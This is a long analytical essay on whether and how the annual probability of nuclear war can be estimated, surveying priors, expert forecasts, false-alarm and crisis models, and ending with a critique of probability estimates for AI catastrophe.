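Daniel Ellsberg raised a harder problem for the betting argument in 1961. He imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning color is red or black. If choices reveal degrees of belief, these people think red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance of being drawn from the unknown urn, although the two chances must add up to 100 percent. No single probability fits their choices, which Ellsberg thought were reasonable.

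*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that most decision theorists consider this dislike of unknown odds misguided. One argument against it is that anybody who distrusts the unknown urn can flip a coin to decide which colour to back, which makes the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. This argument works for urns but not for nuclear war, because a government cannot flip a coin to decide whether it gains or loses from a war, so its ignorance does not cancel out in the same way.

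Defenders of imprecise probability accept Ellsberg's point and no longer require a single probability for each event. They allow a person to set a higher price for selling a bet than for buying it. Someone might pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball from the unknown urn is red, sell that ticket for no less than 60 cents, and do the same for black. She will prefer the known urn for both colours, as Ellsberg's subjects did. Yet nobody can use these bets to guarantee that she loses money, because the two tickets together pay a dollar, and she would buy both for at most 80 cents and sell both for at least $1.20.

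A forecaster can likewise give a range for nuclear war, such as an annual probability between 0.1 and 3 percent. This suits someone like James Acton, who says that he can't estimate the chance of nuclear use to within a factor of ten. The range still rules out 20 percent, and anyone with evidence for a figure outside it can challenge it. A range is a weaker claim than a single figure, but its ends still need defending, since 0.1 percent is no easier to derive than 1 percent. A wider range is not always more honest. Someone who starts with a range from 0 to 100 percent, because they treat every view of the risk as equally admissible, will still have that range after eighty years without nuclear war.

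### What eighty quiet years show

If the annual risk of nuclear war had been constant at about 3.7 percent, the chance of eighty years without one would have been only 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record since 1945 therefore rules out constant rates above about 3.7 percent, but not lower ones.

To get a single estimate from this record, a person needs a prior, which is the weight they give each possible rate before looking at the evidence. Laplace's rule treats all rates as equally likely at the start and gives 1/82, or about 1.2 percent. A rate between 90 and 91 percent a year therefore gets as much initial weight as one between 0 and 1 percent, though nobody believes these are equally likely for nuclear war. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior with more weight near 0 and 100 percent. After N years without the event, it gives an estimate of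 (1/2)/(N + 1), which for eighty years is about 0.6 percent. Another prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten between one in 100,000 and certainty, which suits someone who does not know even the rate's order of magnitude.

| Starting assumption | Initial weight on rates below 1% a year | Estimate for next year after 80 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (Laplace) | 1% | 1.2% | 55% |
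| Jeffreys prior | 6% | 0.6% | 33% |
| Equal weight for each factor of ten | 60% | 0.2% | 12% |

The estimates for next year differ by a factor of six, although they use the same evidence. Eighty years without nuclear war is strong evidence against high annual rates. On Laplace's assumption, it lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 1.2 percent. But it is weak evidence for favoring one low rate over another, because eighty such years had a 92 percent chance at 0.1 percent a year and a 99 percent chance at 0.01 percent. The relative weight a person first gave those two rates therefore stays nearly unchanged, and that weight came from something other than the count of wars.

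The figures in the last column are lower than a reader might expect. Compounding Laplace's 1.2 percent over a century would give 71 percent, but his rule gives 55 percent because each further year of peace would lower the estimate. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* warns that people often make mistakes when they extend a one-year belief to a hundred years. All these figures assume that the underlying rate stays constant, so they can't show whether the war in Ukraine has made the coming year more dangerous than average.

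### Two forecasts for London

Samotsvety tried to answer that question in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The team and three outside forecasters estimated the risk that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Scoblic doubted that anyone could build a base rate for nuclear war, but he made his own forecast to find out where he and Samotsvety disagreed. He put the chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year at 5 percent, and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25 percent, which gives a 1.25 percent chance of both.

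| Question | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO-Russia nuclear exchange within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| London hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people who die, if London is hit | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death within a month from staying in London | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Most of the fifteenfold gap comes from disagreement about what would happen after the first nuclear weapon is used. The sceptic and the forecasters differed by a factor of only 1.6 on the chance of a nuclear exchange itself. That is closer than one would expect on a subject that can barely be estimated, but it is weak evidence that either figure is right. Scoblic had seen the team's forecast before making his own. His 5 percent was the midpoint of a range he thought defensible, and his 25 percent combined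 his own judgement with an informal survey of experts who disagreed widely.

Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Scoblic thought the question about leaving London referred to people who waited until nuclear war had begun on the Continent. The forecasters meant readers who would leave at an earlier warning, and he agreed that those readers would have a better chance. The rest was a disagreement about whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had started. Scoblic first suggested 50 percent as a reasonable figure for a strike on London, since specialists have argued over escalation for decades without much evidence. He then raised it to 65 percent, partly because each side has an incentive to strike before it loses its weapons. He also cited General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said after an annual exercise that it always ends in global nuclear war.

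The forecasters objected that a question should not be assigned 50 percent merely because it is controversial. They were right, but Scoblic was also right to object to their own starting point of 25 percent for each of four outcomes, because there is no basis in ignorance for dividing up the possibilities one way rather than another. Laplace's prior has the same weakness, since it spreads belief evenly over rates when one could equally well spread it evenly over factors of ten. That left reasons about the case itself, such as the forecasters' point that Russian leaders would expect a strike on London to lead to one on Moscow.

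Judgement also entered the forecasts in less visible ways. Nuño Sempere, a member of the team, published a model that applies Laplace's rule to the years since 1953, which gives 1/71 a year, and then halves the result because the rule tends to overestimate. Halving has almost the same effect as switching to the Jeffreys prior. The team also told Scoblic that his baseline was poorly averaged. The researcher Luisa Rodríguez had combined several estimates of a US-Russian nuclear exchange into 0.38 percent a year using their ordinary mean. The forecasters preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high figures and produced 0.13 percent from the same estimates. Scoblic accepted the correction, which cut the figure to about a third without any new information about Russia or the United States.

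The forecasters' averaging was just as sensitive. According to Samotsvety (2022), the eight individual estimates of the London risk ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 deaths per million people, more than a millionfold difference. The team dropped the highest and lowest estimates and reported 24 per million. With all eight included, the figure would have been 3.1. Each forecaster could have been perfectly coherent, and all had good records on other questions. Their disagreement illustrates how little coherence does to make an estimate accurate.

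Events will not easily settle such disagreements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, called wagers and scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts against outcomes, "essentially useless" for this question, though he thought people could still look back and judge their reasoning. Smaller events provide slightly more evidence. Samotsvety gave a 16 percent chance of nuclear use in Ukraine within a year, and none occurred. That result would favour a forecast of 1 percent over Samotsvety's, but only by a factor of about 1.2.

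### Words are not safer than numbers

An analyst who distrusts these figures may prefer to call nuclear war "unlikely" or "a remote possibility". Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that such phrases still express a judgement of probability but hide what it is. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The general who wrote the report later said the phrase was a warning, and that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked. Kennedy believed the Chiefs had endorsed the plan, and after the invasion failed he wondered why nobody had warned him.

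Vague words do not protect officials from overconfidence either. Friedman asked some of the officials in his 2025 survey to answer in the standard vocabulary of American intelligence. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, and statements to which they gave a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time. The officials who used numbers also did badly, and the statements they thought 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. These were quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, and considered analysis may be better. But the results undercut the idea that a cautious official should avoid percentages. A percentage at least allows someone to discover the error. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence made better estimates.

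Friedman calls people who think such judgements too unreliable to use "agnostics". He argues that if they are right, nobody can say that one policy is more likely to succeed than another, and debating policy is pointless. This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects every judgement of likelihood, but a weaker one to Acton, who may be able to say that a hotline reduces the danger without knowing whether the danger is 0.1 percent or 3 percent. Friedman also responds to the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigour. In his experiments with more than six hundred security professionals, explicit probabilities made people more cautious about risking lives and resources. This is evidence against the claim that figures encourage recklessness, though the participants were judging hypothetical operations, not how many missiles to keep on alert.

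Numerical estimates also caused confusion in 2011, when President Obama asked whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 percent, the agency's deputy director said 60, and sceptical reviewers went as low as 30 or 40. Obama complained that the figures disguised uncertainty, and concluded that the odds were fifty-fifty. Friedman faults him for this because the estimates together pointed to about two in three. Charles Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, reviewed the book for the agency's journal. He found it rigorous but thought Friedman gave too little attention to the bureaucratic and political contest in which presidents decide.

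### Stating confidence separately

A better answer to Obama's complaint than an average is for analysts to state their confidence separately from their probability, as Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser recommend. An analyst may give 50 percent both to a fair coin landing heads and to a candidate winning an election he has not followed, but only the figure for the coin has a sound basis. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgement because his analysts had found no other part of the programme. The low confidence, which a probability alone would not have conveyed, mattered most to Bush, and he decided not to bomb the reactor.

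Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three questions: how much the estimate rests on evidence about the case rather than prior assumptions, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. They tested these distinctions with 223 officials at the US National War College, who read about decisions such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. Versions of each story differed in the probability and in the answers to the three questions, and each answer separately influenced how the officials judged the decision.

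Estimates of nuclear war do poorly on the first two questions. The same eighty-year record gives 1.2 percent or 0.2 percent, depending on the prior, and informed people disagree by more than that. An honest statement might therefore be "about 1 percent a year, with low confidence, and anything from 0.1 to 3 percent is defensible". This answers much of Ellsberg's objection, because the listener learns which kind of urn the figure came from. On the third question, Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that for highly speculative matters, such as a war between the United States and China by a given year, more study is unlikely to change the estimate before a decision is due. If the same is true of nuclear war, a government gains little by delaying a decision about its forces to wait for a better estimate.

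## The reply that the risk can be estimated in parts

Eighty years without a nuclear war cannot show whether the annual risk is nearer 1.2 percent or 0.2 percent. But analysts can also count events that fall short of war. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss that has come up tails, for peace, sixty-six times in a row. An analyst who counts only the results treats 1962 like any other year, although the coin stood on its edge during the Cuban Missile Crisis that October. Recording how often such near misses happen, and how serious they are, gives the analyst more evidence about the annual risk.

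### Accident chains

Engineers use near misses in this way in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by breaking it into chains of events and combining their probabilities. A standard definition in this field, from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), treats risk as a set of triplets. Each triplet describes one possible accident, how likely it is, and what its consequences would be. Estimating the annual probability of nuclear war requires only the first two parts of each triplet, but it requires them for every route to war.

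Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accident before July 2000. That month a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. The full chain had never occurred before, but its first two steps were common. Concorde's tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. An analyst could have estimated the chances of the last two steps from other aircraft and multiplied the four numbers. Hellman thinks the result might have grounded the plane. He grants that this is hindsight, and Concorde had many other problems that might have led to a crash, including cracked wings, lost pieces of rudder and 152 recorded engine problems.

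The multiplication works only if each probability is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, and if the list of chains is close to complete. Hellman acknowledges an added difficulty with nuclear war. Crises come in degrees, whereas a cooling pump either works or has failed, and most of the steps toward war are human decisions.

### Two false alarms in 27 minutes

The earliest public models concerned false alarms. Baum (2018) reports in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that Bernard Bereanu of the Centre of Mathematical Statistics in Bucharest concluded in the early 1980s that nuclear war would eventually occur with probability 1. This conclusion depended on his assumptions that false alarms occur at random, that a country launches whenever it cannot resolve an alarm before the missiles would land, and that missile flight times keep falling. Baum replies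 that missile speeds have hardly changed and that officers have declined to launch on alarms they had not yet resolved.

Barbara Marsh took more of her numbers from records. Six false alarms at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, prompted her thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985). Her data suggested about one false alarm a year. Under one American launch policy, satellites and radar both had to report an attack within the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile, which she calculated as 27 minutes. If each system raises one false alarm a year at a random moment, the chance that the second raises its alarm within 27 minutes after the first is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Such a coincidence should happen once in roughly 20,000 years. For missiles from submarines, which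 allow only nine minutes, the figure is once in about 60,000 years.

These figures depend on the two alarms being independent. If one satellite alarm in 1,000 had a cause that also set off the radar alarm, that cause alone would produce 0.001 double alarms a year, and the total would be about twenty times Marsh's figure. The calculation is based on seven years of records with about one alarm a year, which is too little data to detect a shared cause that rare, so it cannot rule out a twentyfold error.

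Shared causes have also produced failures elsewhere in the warning system. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes how America's bomber command lost contact with both its warning radar in Greenland and NORAD in November 1961. This looked like an attack, so the command ordered its alert force to prepare for take-off. The failure of a single telephone switch in Colorado had cut both connections, because AT&T had not built separate circuits as it was supposed to. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer, which then displayed a full Soviet attack even though neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything.

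The 1979 alarm also illustrates a safeguard, because staff checked the sensors, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. Even a double alarm leads to war only if people believe it and act on it. Marsh's figure is therefore too high as a probability of war if the alarms are independent, but it may be much too low if they are not.

### From a crisis to a war

Hellman began with political crises instead of sensors. In 2008 he estimated the annual probability that a crisis over Cuba would lead to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. He later explained each input in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

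| Step | Hellman's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Record: three events in fifty years |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | Record: one of the three did |
| The crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Opinions of Americans who managed the 1962 crisis |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Hellman's own judgement |

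Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.02 percent a year, and multiplying the highest gives 0.5 percent. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman recalls the third range as 1 to 50 percent, but his handout and Baum and colleagues both give 10 to 50 percent. Only the 10 to 50 percent range produces his published lower figure.

The first two steps contain less information than they seem to. Hellman's three events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American missile defences in Eastern Europe. If another analyst listed ten, the answer would be the same, because 3/50 times 1/3 is 1/50, and so is 10/50 times 1/10. The only historical data in these steps is one crisis in fifty years. At the 95 percent confidence level, that is compatible with any constant rate from about 0.05 percent to 11 percent a year. Baum objects that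 Hellman should have used ranges for these steps too. By 2021 Hellman had merged the two steps into one, arguing that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

The other two steps account for the whole width of Hellman's range. For the third step, the participants' estimates ran from Bundy's 1 percent to Kennedy's upper figure of 50. Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because the Americans had not known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. This is a good reason to raise Bundy's figure, but it doesn't explain why his range for this step should start at 10 percent rather than 3. If it started at 1 percent, the lower end of the final estimate would be a tenth as high.

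History can inform such judgements, though sometimes only slightly. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order that he feared would start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50 percent as a first rough estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed with the American, since one of the two generals favoured the action. An estimate based on two generals could be very far off.

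Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out Berlin, Kashmir and every other place where a war might start, and including them could only raise the total. But it is a lower bound only if he didn't overestimate the probabilities of the steps he included, and two of those estimates are judgements.

### Whether a rough bound is enough

In 2021 Hellman estimated the annual risk by looking for upper and lower limits instead of multiplying four numbers as he had before. An annual risk of 10 percent is too high, because at that rate the chance of sixty-six years without nuclear war is about one in a thousand. He considers 0.1 percent too low, because at that rate current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the danger became large. With one major crisis every sixty-six years, that period would include fifteen crises like the one over Cuba, and he thinks at least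 one would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore puts the risk at 1 percent to the nearest power of ten, meaning anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

The upper limit is sound if the risk is roughly constant. The lower limit is his judgement about Cuba converted into an annual rate. With one major crisis every sixty-six years, the annual risk is 0.1 percent only if each crisis has about a one-in-fifteen chance of ending in nuclear war. At Bundy's odds of one in 100, the annual risk would be 0.015 percent.

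Hellman argues that even such rough limits can settle whether relying on nuclear deterrence indefinitely is reasonable. James Schlesinger, a former American defense secretary, said that the country would need deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara believed that relying on it indefinitely would destroy nations. Schlesinger's position would be reasonable if deterrence failed about once in a hundred million years, which is about how often an asteroid large enough to cause extinction hits the Earth. If the risk of failure were 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. Hellman also compared his 2008 range to the danger of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

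His handout suggests that most people would not accept a risk above one in 10,000 a year. Even Bundy's odds yield about one in 6,600, so Hellman's conclusion holds even if his weakest step is far off. This is an advantage of asking for an order of magnitude rather than a precise figure. But the estimate doesn't cover the risks of a world without nuclear deterrence, which might have more large conventional wars. As Baum points out, a case for or against disarmament has to compare how frequent and how destructive wars would be with and without nuclear weapons.

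A rough figure can also go out of date quickly. Hellman (2022) wrote in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and that the war in Ukraine had raised this to once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rose from about 1 percent to about 17 percent. The older estimate could not have predicted that rise, because it used a constant rate on the grounds that nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come.

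### The decision to launch

A false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack. In 1986 the political scientist Michael Wallace and two colleagues applied American false-alarm data from the same period as Marsh's to a thirty-day crisis. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, reports their result as about a 50 percent chance of inadvertent nuclear war, whereas Marsh's double alarm would occur once in 20,000 years. Much of the difference arises because Wallace's group treated even a single alarm as dangerous if staff could not explain it in time. They estimated only the chance of such an unexplained alarm and did not model whether a leader would then launch.

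Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. Their model combines calm periods, crises and the launch decision in a fault tree, a diagram with the accident at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, so their probabilities multiply, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, so their rates add.

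On this tree, a false alarm usually has to pass through three conferences. NORAD staff hold the first when one sensor reports a possible attack, and they held between 43 and 255 a year from 1977 to 1983. They usually hold the second after another kind of sensor seems to confirm the report, and each of those years had either none or two. The third includes the president. No American false alarm is known to have reached it, but a Russian one reached the equivalent stage in 1995, when radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile. In the model, a first-level alarm can skip a stage during a crisis if it stays unexplained for too long.

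Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range of values, sampled 10,000 combinations and calculated an annual probability from each. They did this under two assumptions about when leaders might believe a false alarm.

| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Median | Mean | 90% range | Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
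| In calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02–7% | 0.3% |
| Only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001–5% | 0.03% |

The highest value in the first range is 350 times the lowest, and in the second it is 5,000 times the lowest. The means are well above the medians because a few combinations of inputs produce very high risks. Someone who accepted the model and wanted one probability for the coming year would use the mean. The mean in the first row equals Gross's 2 percent for nuclear war of every kind, although the model covers only one way that one pair of countries could start a nuclear war.

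The range is wide partly because almost no data exist on the leaders' decision. For events that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues applied the method behind Laplace's rule to the known cases. With one case, the Norwegian rocket, and no launch, this method gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch the next time, with a 90 percent range from 3 to 78 percent. They admit that the approach is perhaps at its weakest here. Breaking the problem into parts still requires the arbitrary starting assumption that was a problem for estimates based on eighty years without nuclear war. The assumption now enters at the last step, where there is only one case to correct it.

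When the same method is applied to the second conference, halving the number of false alarms since 1975 would lower the estimated risk by less than half. This is because fewer harmless alarms would also mean less evidence that staff recognise them as harmless.

History provides only a weak check on the results. Barrett and colleagues calculate that thirty-seven years without an inadvertent war would be evidence only against a mean estimate above 8 percent a year. Their alarm data were already thirty years old in 2013, because NORAD had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. They also assume that Russia's warning system behaves much like America's.

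### Sixty-one percent for the Cold War

Lundgren estimated in retrospect that the chance of a nuclear war during the Cold War was 61 percent. He combined the chances of three routes to war: a crisis leading directly to nuclear war (13 percent), a mishap being mistaken for an attack (44 percent), and a conventional world war turning nuclear (19 percent). The chance of avoiding all three is 0.87 × 0.56 × 0.81, or about 39 percent, so the absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence against his estimate.

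Lundgren took as his prior the midpoint between Kennedy's and Bundy's odds for the Cuban crisis, 21.3 percent. He assumed that war would have required a major military step, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and cut the figure to 11.5 percent because no such step occurred. Counting the Cold War's other crises, which also ended without one, brought it down to 7.5 percent. He also tested his assumptions by halving or doubling all ten main inputs. The total fell to 16 percent when every change lowered the risk and rose to 95 percent when every change raised it. These adjustments and tests count against Baum's criticism that the model relies on the 21.3 percent figure and ignores uncertainty.

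Mishaps contribute most to the total, and most of their contribution comes from one incident. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five incoming American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts this as a mistake by the Soviet command system that Petrov's report happened to cover up, the only one of its kind in his data. Without it, his estimate of the risk from mishaps that actually occurred drops from 35 to 15 percent. Adding the crises that actually occurred gives 44 percent with Petrov's case and 27 percent without it. Someone who thinks Petrov was simply doing his job well would therefore reach a much lower figure from the same history.

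Lundgren's model also shows why the steps cannot be estimated separately. He puts the risk from a crisis like the one over Cuba at 14 percent in 1962, but 37 percent if it had come after about 1976, when both sides were under more pressure to launch on warning. By his count, the last major crisis of the Cold War was in 1973. An average over the whole period would miss that the major crises came before the most dangerous launch policies.

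He goes further than Hellman by estimating what nuclear weapons prevented. Based on the wars of earlier centuries, he expects that a world without nuclear weapons would have had 1.34 world wars since 1945. In his model, deterrence prevented about two world wars for each nuclear war it risked. He considers this a bad trade because a nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a world war. The evidence for his estimate of what deterrence prevented is very weak. It depends on the share of world wars that nuclear weapons deter, and his 95 percent interval for that share runs from 0.5 to 99.94 percent because sixty-six years without a world war barely constrain it.

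### Fourteen routes to war

The earlier models cover one, two or three routes to war. Baum and colleagues tried to include them all, and wrote the total annual rate as

λNW = λT·PT + λF·PF

Here λT is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and PT is the chance that a given threat does. λF is the yearly rate at which a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, and PF is the chance that it fires back. The first term covers six scenarios: a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, each of which can escalate on purpose or by mistake. The second term covers eight scenarios, of which four begin with a real explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four begin with a false alarm.

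Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents since 1945, including the one actual nuclear war, as evidence for the equation. They did not calculate a final figure because that would have required considerable guesswork. Counting incidents helps to estimate the two rates, although the count is uneven because American records are more open than most. The probabilities are harder to estimate because they depend on how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. They found no incidents for two scenarios. This does not make the risk zero, but any small number an analyst assigns to it will come from a prior.

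The four quantities also rise and fall together. In a tense period there are more threats and more false alarms, and leaders are more likely to act on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crises occupy 1 percent of the time. In calm periods, false beliefs of attack arise at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a launch. In crises, they arise at a rate of one a year, and each has a 10 percent chance. The true annual risk is 0.11 percent, nearly all of it from crises. An analyst who averaged the rate and the probability separately over time, then multiplied the averages, would get 0.02 percent, about a fifth of the true risk.

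No list of scenarios can be shown to be complete. An American who drew one up in 1963 would have had no reason to include the Soviet submarines' nuclear torpedoes. Baum and colleagues allow for this by making their model easy to extend. Still, an estimate built from known scenarios omits the risk from unknown ones, so it will be too low, and nobody can say by how much.

### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a fuel tank, terrorists and governments can respond to the safeguards an analyst studies. Barrett and colleagues assume that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis between the United States and Russia. If leaders launch on false alarms only in crises, this assumption makes the risk from terrorism appear negligible, with a median of 0.0000008 a year for alarms serious enough to reach a leader. But a group that wanted to start a war would attack during a crisis, a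 possibility Barrett and colleagues raise themselves, and the estimate would then be worthless.

Barrett and colleagues' proposal to keep submarines at a distance has a similar weakness. It lowers the modelled risk because leaders get more time to check an alarm. But once each country relies on the other's submarines staying away, a government planning a surprise attack has a new reason to bring its own close. They recommend studying that danger before adopting the measure, but their model does not include it.

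This objection affects some parts more than others. Engineers can estimate how often computer chips fail without predicting what the president of Russia will do. But the frequency of crises, their outcomes and the effect of a new policy all depend on people who anticipate one another's actions.

### Comparisons instead of totals

Officials have made little use of any of these models. In a later paper for RAND, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The defense authorisation act for 2020 required the Pentagon to commission a study of such methods, and the National Academies published the first part in 2023 as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*.

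The committee did not estimate the risk, and concluded that the policy relevance of an overall analysis is unclear because the uncertainties are so large and decision makers differ in how much risk they will accept. It was more favourable to narrower questions, such as how reliable a country's stockpile is, which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit, or how much different investments would reduce a particular danger. It sorted the routes to nuclear war into seven overlapping classes, including preventive, accidental and unauthorised war, and warned that analysts who leave out classes they can imagine will underestimate the risk.

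Two risks can sometimes be compared even when neither can be estimated, because an unknown factor appears in both and cancels. If a leader's chance of launching on a false alarm is p, and a measure cuts the number of serious false alarms by two thirds, the risk from such alarms falls by two thirds whether p is 1 percent or 50 percent. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping both countries' submarines at a distance reduces the median risk to a third under one assumption and a tenth under the other. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but much less so than the risk itself. The unknown factors don't cancel when the two risks depend on different human decisions. For example, a government deciding how quickly its missiles should be ready to fire has to weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a deliberate enemy attack.

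The Johns Hopkins study reached a compatible view from a wider set of methods. In its closing chapter, *Reflections*, Scouras sees some value in historical case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory, but thinks none is sufficient alone and wants analysts to combine their results. Bennett argues in *Historical Case Study* that close study of individual crises does not need many cases. Such work could improve the weakest inputs in Hellman's chain, since it concerns what leaders knew and what stopped them.

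Combining methods adds less when they share evidence. The models by Hellman, by Lundgren, and by Barrett and colleagues all give figures near 1 or 2 percent a year, but these figures are not fully independent. Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman, Lundgren took Kennedy's and Bundy's odds from Hellman's 2008 paper, and all three models depend heavily on the Cuban missile crisis.

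## The case against probabilities of AI catastrophe

People who estimate the probability of nuclear war can draw on decades of recorded false alarms and crises, but there is much less evidence for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no method can justify any of the figures that people cite to governments. The essay is mainly about human extinction caused by AI within a stated period, such as before 2100.

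Podvig thought a probability of nuclear strikes was meaningless because there are too few cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor object to AI forecasts for a different reason, which they call empirical. They think the existing forecasts are extremely unreliable and lack the justification that public policy needs, though in theory this could change. They largely agree that giving a unique event a probability is fine in principle, and they do not object to AI forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies.

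### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgement. Most risk estimates are inductive. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20 percent. The choice matters more for a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, which one could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

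Scoblic had made the same objection about nuclear war, arguing that conventional wars were too different to supply a base rate. The objection is stronger for AI, because nobody doubts that nuclear weapons exist and work. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a clearly correct reference class and that AI differs from other events in degree, so their argument depends on a point where a comparison becomes too loose to use, and they don't say where that point is.

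Critics of probabilities of AI catastrophe accept estimates of asteroid risk because a good enough theory can make up for a lack of cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Physicists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's agriculture. The method works because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

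*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism to show that the same kind of extrapolation fails where people are involved. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the number of deaths followed a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole of humanity gives a three in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover three powers of ten in the number of deaths and the extension covers seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the probability a thousand times smaller. Titotal adds that even for asteroids, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that people would deflect one.

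Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. That assumption is doubtful and has no bearing on loss of control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of AI catastrophe into four components, much as Hellman divided the path from a Cuban crisis to nuclear war. Hellman could take two of his four inputs from history, but the economists knew of no expert estimates for any of theirs and declined to predict the total.

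Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining kind of estimate, one based on subjective judgement, still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and only spares the forecaster from explaining them. They point to a 2022 tournament in which, after months of debate, high estimates from AI experts were still at least a hundred times the low estimates from skilled forecasters. The forecasters' written reasons contained few models and much speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. A forecaster with a model would still have to estimate the chance that the model was wrong, without being able to get that number from the model itself.

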